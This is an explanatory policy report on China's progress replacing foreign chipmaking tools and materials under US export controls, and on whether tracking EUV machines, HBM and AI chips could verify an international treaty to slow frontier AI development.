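Chinese toolmakers gained ground quickly after October 2022. Three were among the world's 20 largest in 2025, up from one in 2022, and Naura, the biggest, rose from eighth place to fifth. VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn* puts the Chinese share above 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition, where American companies had been strong and Washington restricted their sales. Chinese producers have barely replaced Japanese photoresist, which offers a rough comparison because Japan kept selling it freely until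 at least late 2025.

This pattern supports the toolmakers' argument but doesn't prove it, because an etching machine may be easier to copy than a resist that has to suit each layer of each chip. Beijing was also changing its own policy, and now requires new production lines to use at least 50 percent Chinese equipment and subsidises up to 15 percent of the purchase. Those measures could explain much of the growth even without foreign export controls, although Beijing might not have imposed them so firmly if Washington had not restricted the trade.

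EUV lithography is the main example of a foreign input China has not replaced. ASML has been unable to sell EUV machines to China since 2019, longer than any comparable restriction on other chipmaking tools, and the Chinese substitute is still a prototype. Roger Sheng of the research firm Gartner, quoted by ECNS, says Chinese fabs increasingly use domestic tools "with the exception of lithography machines". Export controls bring Chinese suppliers customers and political attention, but these can't quickly make up for the optics and decades of experience the suppliers lack.

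Controls probably speed up replacement more where a Chinese product is already good enough to use than where it isn't. If so, the toolmakers' warning was weak for immersion lithography in 2022, when China had no machines to sell, but is stronger now that Aishengna has machines in customer trials.

### What would count as replacement

China has replaced a foreign input when its fabs could permanently lose the foreign supplier and keep making the same chips at a similar rate. Chinese companies would have to make the product, supply its critical components and ingredients, and keep it working year after year. A domestic product can have a high percentage of local parts and still not meet this standard.

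To replace foreign immersion lithography machines, China would have to produce perhaps 90 a year, as many as its companies bought abroad in 2024, with alignment good enough for multiple patterning. Aishengna hopes to make 20 in 2027. In memory, CXMT would have to supply Huawei and other designers with enough modern HBM once the Samsung stockpile runs out. For ArF resist, a fab would have to run most of its advanced layers on Chinese products made from Chinese resin. A Chinese EUV machine would have to print chips that a manufacturer sells in quantity, a much harder standard than Beijing's goal of getting working chips from the prototype by 2028.

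The Senate text of the MATCH Act sets a stricter test, based on whether chipmakers outside China would willingly use the Chinese tool. That is close to requiring competitive cost, the last stage on the scale, which Beijing does not need to reach. If domestic machines and memory reach volume production at twice the foreign price, a government that puts security first can pay the difference, and foreign suppliers will no longer be able to stop production by refusing to sell.

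## Whether control of chip inputs can set the pace of frontier AI

Export controls could keep China short of chips for another decade without slowing frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build those models, and they don't need an export licence to buy chips for use in the United States.

Washington could slow American frontier AI companies directly by passing a law, without help from ASML or Seoul. The usual objection is that a Chinese company would catch up in the meantime, and export controls affect the pace of frontier AI by making that harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the federal government could regulate frontier development alone, at least in the short term, if chip controls and very strong security around model weights protected the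 American lead.

How long the United States could pause depends on the size of its lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that it could stop for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody else did, they expected the next developer to catch up in a couple of years. Tighter controls on China might lengthen the six months, but that would help only if the US government were willing to pause, and the MATCH Act's sponsors want the lead for military reasons. A lasting limit has to bind every country that can train frontier models.

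### The case for a brake at the fab

The most detailed case for using the chokepoints this way comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose researchers think AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Readers who doubt that can still follow the argument. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a government that wants to slow or steer AI needs largely the same mechanisms as one that wants to halt it.

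A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. A few fabs make nearly all of these chips, and the fabs depend on a handful of suppliers for HBM and EUV machines. Barnett thinks counting chips as they leave the factory would be considerably easier than finding them after they have been sold. A secret second supply chain would be hard to build, since new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. He therefore wants governments to keep the industry concentrated and to allow exports of chipmaking tools only to countries likely to accept inspections later.

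Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty led by the United States and China, each with a veto. Inspectors would follow AI chips from the memory and logic fabs through packaging to a registered data centre, and any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell one another finished chips, but sales of chipmaking tools would need American and Chinese consent, because a country could import enough equipment for a fab, leave the treaty and make chips for years. The two governments could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips at enough to replace ageing ones and allow modest growth.

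An earlier plan by some of the same researchers would stop all production of new AI chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that rival states could easily check such a moratorium, for instance with satellite images and electricity data. They consider the means to shut down fabs verifiably to be technically ready, but say that inspecting working fabs would still take significant effort.

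Compliance is easy to check from outside only if a fab shuts down completely. AI chips used about 12 percent of the most advanced logic wafers in 2025, so closing the leading fabs would mostly stop the production of other chips, such as phone processors. If the fabs stayed open to make those other chips, inspectors would have to go inside to check that no AI chips were being made. They could recognise AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

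### What suppliers and governments would have to do

Scher and colleagues leave many practical details to annexes that negotiators would write later. The table shows one way to apply their scheme to the companies involved.

| Who | What they would do | Government responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASML | report where each machine goes and get approval before shipping it | Netherlands |
| SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | count HBM stacks and report who receives them | South Korea, United States |
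| TSMC and other logic fabs | admit inspectors and count AI dies | mainly Taiwan |
| Packaging plants | match dies and stacks against finished accelerators | mainly Taiwan |
| Nvidia and other designers | register each accelerator and its owner | United States |
| SMIC, CXMT, Huawei | accept the same counts and inspections | China |

Photoresist makers have no role here, because the same products go into chips of every kind.

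The counting would have to be precise. The American licence exemption for older HBM tolerates a mismatch of up to 1 percent in suppliers' stack counts. A million accelerators with eight stacks each use 8 million stacks:

1% × 8 million = 80,000 stacks

80,000 / 8 = 10,000 accelerators

A tolerance that suits an export licence could therefore hide enough chips for a frontier training run.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing claims the island and would object to Taiwan signing an international agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

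The treaty would require the Dutch to give up more control than the MATCH Act would. The United States and China could each veto a sale by ASML, and the Netherlands would have no vote unless they let it join their council. The Dutch government says the United States is not the boss of Veldhoven, where ASML is based, so it would need a strong reason to give both countries a veto. Fear of AI could be one, and the treaty's supporters are counting on that fear to grow.

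Monitoring could later move into the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the devices a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant counters of a chip's calculations, are also the least developed. It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread use another four years. If work began now, such devices would be common between about 2032 and 2035, and Chinese EUV machines might be in production by then. Until then, much of the monitoring would depend on inspectors and cameras.

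### From a machine order to a trained model

A government that wanted to slow AI by stopping sales of EUV machines would wait years to see the effect. The table assumes that the fab building and the data centre are ready. The first and third rows draw on figures from ASML and Epoch AI, and the others are rough judgements.

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Order to delivery of an EUV machine | 12 to 24 months |
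| Installation and adjustment in the fab | 6 to 12 months |
| Logic wafer to finished accelerator | 4 to 6 months |
| Installation in a data centre | 1 to 3 months |
| Training and testing a model | 3 to 6 months |
| Total | 26 to 51 months |

A new fab can take longer to build than the machine. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* by upcurious describes one that will not produce wafers until the second half of 2028.

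Cloud companies commit money just as early. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel says that much of Google's roughly $180 billion of investment this year pays for data centres due in 2027 and deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029. A company that has already spent this money will fight a rule that leaves its data centres without chips.

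Cutting off high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would work much faster than cutting off Dutch lithography machines, because packaging plants need the memory about eight weeks before an accelerator ships and memory makers have already sold all their output. It would also do less harm to products unrelated to AI, and the makers would probably move the wafers to ordinary DRAM. The South Korean and Taiwanese governments therefore matter more than the Dutch government for quickly slowing the supply of new AI hardware.

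### Machines and memory for a gigawatt

The industry measures AI computing capacity by the electric power it uses. Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a summary of the Patel interview, says that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 2 million EUV exposures, which it equates to about 3.5 EUV machines (working for a year). upcurious gives about 55,000 logic wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers for the same gigawatt. With 20 EUV exposures on a logic wafer and a guess of five on a DRAM wafer, the two estimates fit together:

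55,000 × 20 + 170,000 × 5 ≈ 1.95 million exposures

Patel expects the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. If all of it used Rubin chips, it would need

20 × 3.5 = 70 machines

ASML counted 314 EUV machines in operation in mid-2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of AI chips a year, 20 gigawatts would take up 22 percent of them. If fabs used every machine for AI, they could supply about 90 gigawatts a year. That is an upper limit, since older machines are slower and a fab can't switch all its lines to AI chips.

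If ASML stopped selling EUV machines tomorrow and AI companies wanted to double the capacity they add each year, they would reach the 90-gigawatt limit in a little over two years by outbidding phone and computer makers for wafers. A freeze on new machines would therefore hurt phone buyers well before it stopped the growth of AI.

The ceiling rises quickly if EUV machine sales continue. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on the interview, projects about 700 EUV machines by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year. It assumes ASML will make about 100 machines a year by then, but ASML has since said it may have capacity for about 110 in 2028.

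Memory is the tighter constraint. At 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts in a year would take 3.4 million wafers, or about 283,000 a month. CXMT's entire production at the end of 2025 was 265,000 a month.

### If new supply stopped

A complete stop to new AI chips would leave the existing ones running. To see what they can do, take a gigawatt of H100s, the Nvidia chip from 2022. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, a gigawatt runs about 700,000 of them. Each can do 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the treaty uses for its counts, and training might achieve 40 percent of that:

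700,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some well-known models of 2025 needed. These chips would pass that limit in about an hour:

10²⁴ / (2.8 × 10²⁰) ≈ 3,600 seconds

According to Patel, OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of capacity in March 2026 and could have five or more by the end of the year. Neither company could use all of it for training, because customers need much of it. But even one gigawatt reserved for training could be enough to train a long series of models far above the limit.

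How long owners could keep going without new chips depends on how fast their existing ones wear out. If they lose 10 percent of their remaining chips each year, half are left after 6.6 years; at 20 percent, half are left after 3.1 years. Owners commonly assume a working life of about five years, but they would have good reason to run chips longer if they couldn't buy new ones. They already do this when supply is short. Patel reports that some AI laboratories have agreed to rent H100s for two to three more years at up to $2.40 an hour, when the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run.

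If chip production stopped, computing capacity would fall to half of today's level in roughly three to seven years. This would also prevent a great deal of growth. Barnett and colleagues cite 2025 forecasts that AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

Scher and colleagues want inspectors to find existing chips as well. Their proposed treaty would give governments 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into registered facilities. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of under 100 to be quite difficult to find. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because nobody has reliable records of them, and any large hidden stock could support a secret training run.

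### Getting more from the same chips

Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Hardware limits weaken at the same rate. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how long the same cluster would take to match a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today.

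| Yearly improvement | Today | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 731 days | 244 days | 81 days |
| 60 times | 731 days | 12 days | 5 hours |

The wide range makes planning difficult. Officials could tighten the limits every year or two if the low estimate is right, but under the high estimate the limits would be useless before a treaty body could meet to revise them.

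Barnett and colleagues suggested that a production moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without restricting research, but that looks too optimistic. If methods improved threefold each year, they would make up for a hundredfold loss of hardware in a little over four years. If they improved sixtyfold each year, this would take about 13 months. Progress might slow without new chips, since researchers need computing power to test ideas, but it would have to slow enormously for the delay to last decades.

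The later papers are more cautious. Barnett says governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. He argues that such restrictions might be practical because few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the number at thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers. But many researchers would object to state control of their work, and monitoring them would help much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

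Developers could also spread a training run over many small clusters. In principle, 100 clusters of 16 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in two years, a hundred times the treaty's limit, though slow connections between the clusters would waste some of that capacity. Barnett proposes limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he concedes a competent adversary might evade the providers. Distributed training is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres.

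A finished model is even harder to contain, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so such a model would fit on a cluster that the treaty doesn't monitor. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett accepts this and concludes that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, since control over chip inputs would come too late after that.

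### How far China trails, and why

Chinese models trailed the best US models in 2026, but not by far. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index in September. The best score for an openly available Chinese model was 46.3, which Xiaomi claimed for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The gap in scores can't be converted directly into months, and a Chinese company may have a better model that it hasn't released. The six-month estimate from 2025 is still the most useful measure of the delay, but it may be out of date.

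China is much further behind in computing power. No official count exists, but a rough estimate for 2026 can combine three sources of chips:

- 879,000 advanced chips that the US Commerce Department approved for export between December 2025 and May 2026;
- about 290,000 accelerators that CXMT's memory could supply;
- about 550,000 more, if Huawei and others used half of the Samsung memory stockpile this year.

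At 1.4 kilowatts each, these 1.7 million accelerators would need about 2.4 gigawatts. New American capacity is 20 gigawatts, a lead of about eight to one.

The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and it assumes every approved chip arrived. It also compares power use, although many of the American chips are newer and do more computing per watt.

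Controls explain part of this gap. Chinese companies would surely have bought more Nvidia chips if they could, and about half of the 2.4 gigawatts depends on American export approvals. But money matters too. SemiAnalysis forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would invest about $600 billion in 2026, and Chinese companies might not have matched that even without the controls.

It is harder to say how much of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from the controls. If better methods cut the operations needed for the same performance threefold each year, an eightfold shortage of computing power amounts to a delay of about 1.9 years. If the yearly cut is sixtyfold, the delay is about six months. The 2025 estimate of the Chinese delay is at the bottom of that range, so the shortage could account for all of it. But American companies also led before the broad controls of October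 2022, and nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without the controls.

### The calls to pace AI and the US-China dialogue

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for frontier AI development to slow down. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Companies can take that step without any limit on chips. Global cooperation would raise the question of how countries could check on one another, and chip tracking could help with that.

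Two weeks later Washington and Beijing agreed to keep talking about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected a meeting by November. In nearly identical statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to provide a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

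Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 or 11 November that the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on training or chip production.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect little more than a system for reporting incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. Such a system would be far less intrusive than letting foreign inspectors into a fab, though Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building.

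The US and China also discuss AI as part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes the AI agreement as part of an eight-point package that included tariff cuts. This lets negotiators trade concessions on chips for concessions on safety, but a dispute over tariffs or minerals could interrupt the safety talks.

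### Whether controls make China less likely to agree

Beijing would have reason to distrust a production cap proposed by the country that already denies it chips. A cap that only let each country replace its ageing chips would make the American lead permanent. Equal limits would let China catch up, and the US administration would have to explain to Congress why it had given up the country's advantage. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their plan's drawbacks.

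Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says cooperation is also complicated because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

Export controls also give the United States something to offer China. The draft treaty lets members buy chips and denies them to everyone else, which would mean little to China if it could already buy all it wanted. Cold War history suggests that export controls and arms inspections can coexist. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive missile inspections in 1987 and 1991, while Western governments still restricted semiconductor exports to the Soviet bloc. But those two countries had roughly comparable nuclear forces, whereas the United States is well ahead of China in computing power.

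The September agreement shows that existing controls don't rule out talks. Tighter controls could still make a future treaty harder to verify, because they would give China more reason to build its own supply chain. Inspectors would then have more plants to visit and fewer foreign suppliers whose records they could check. This risk is smaller for EUV machines, which China is far from replacing, than for immersion machines, where Chinese models are already in customer trials. A ban on servicing would also remove ASML's engineers from advanced Chinese fabs, where they are one of the few outside sources of information about what the fabs can make.
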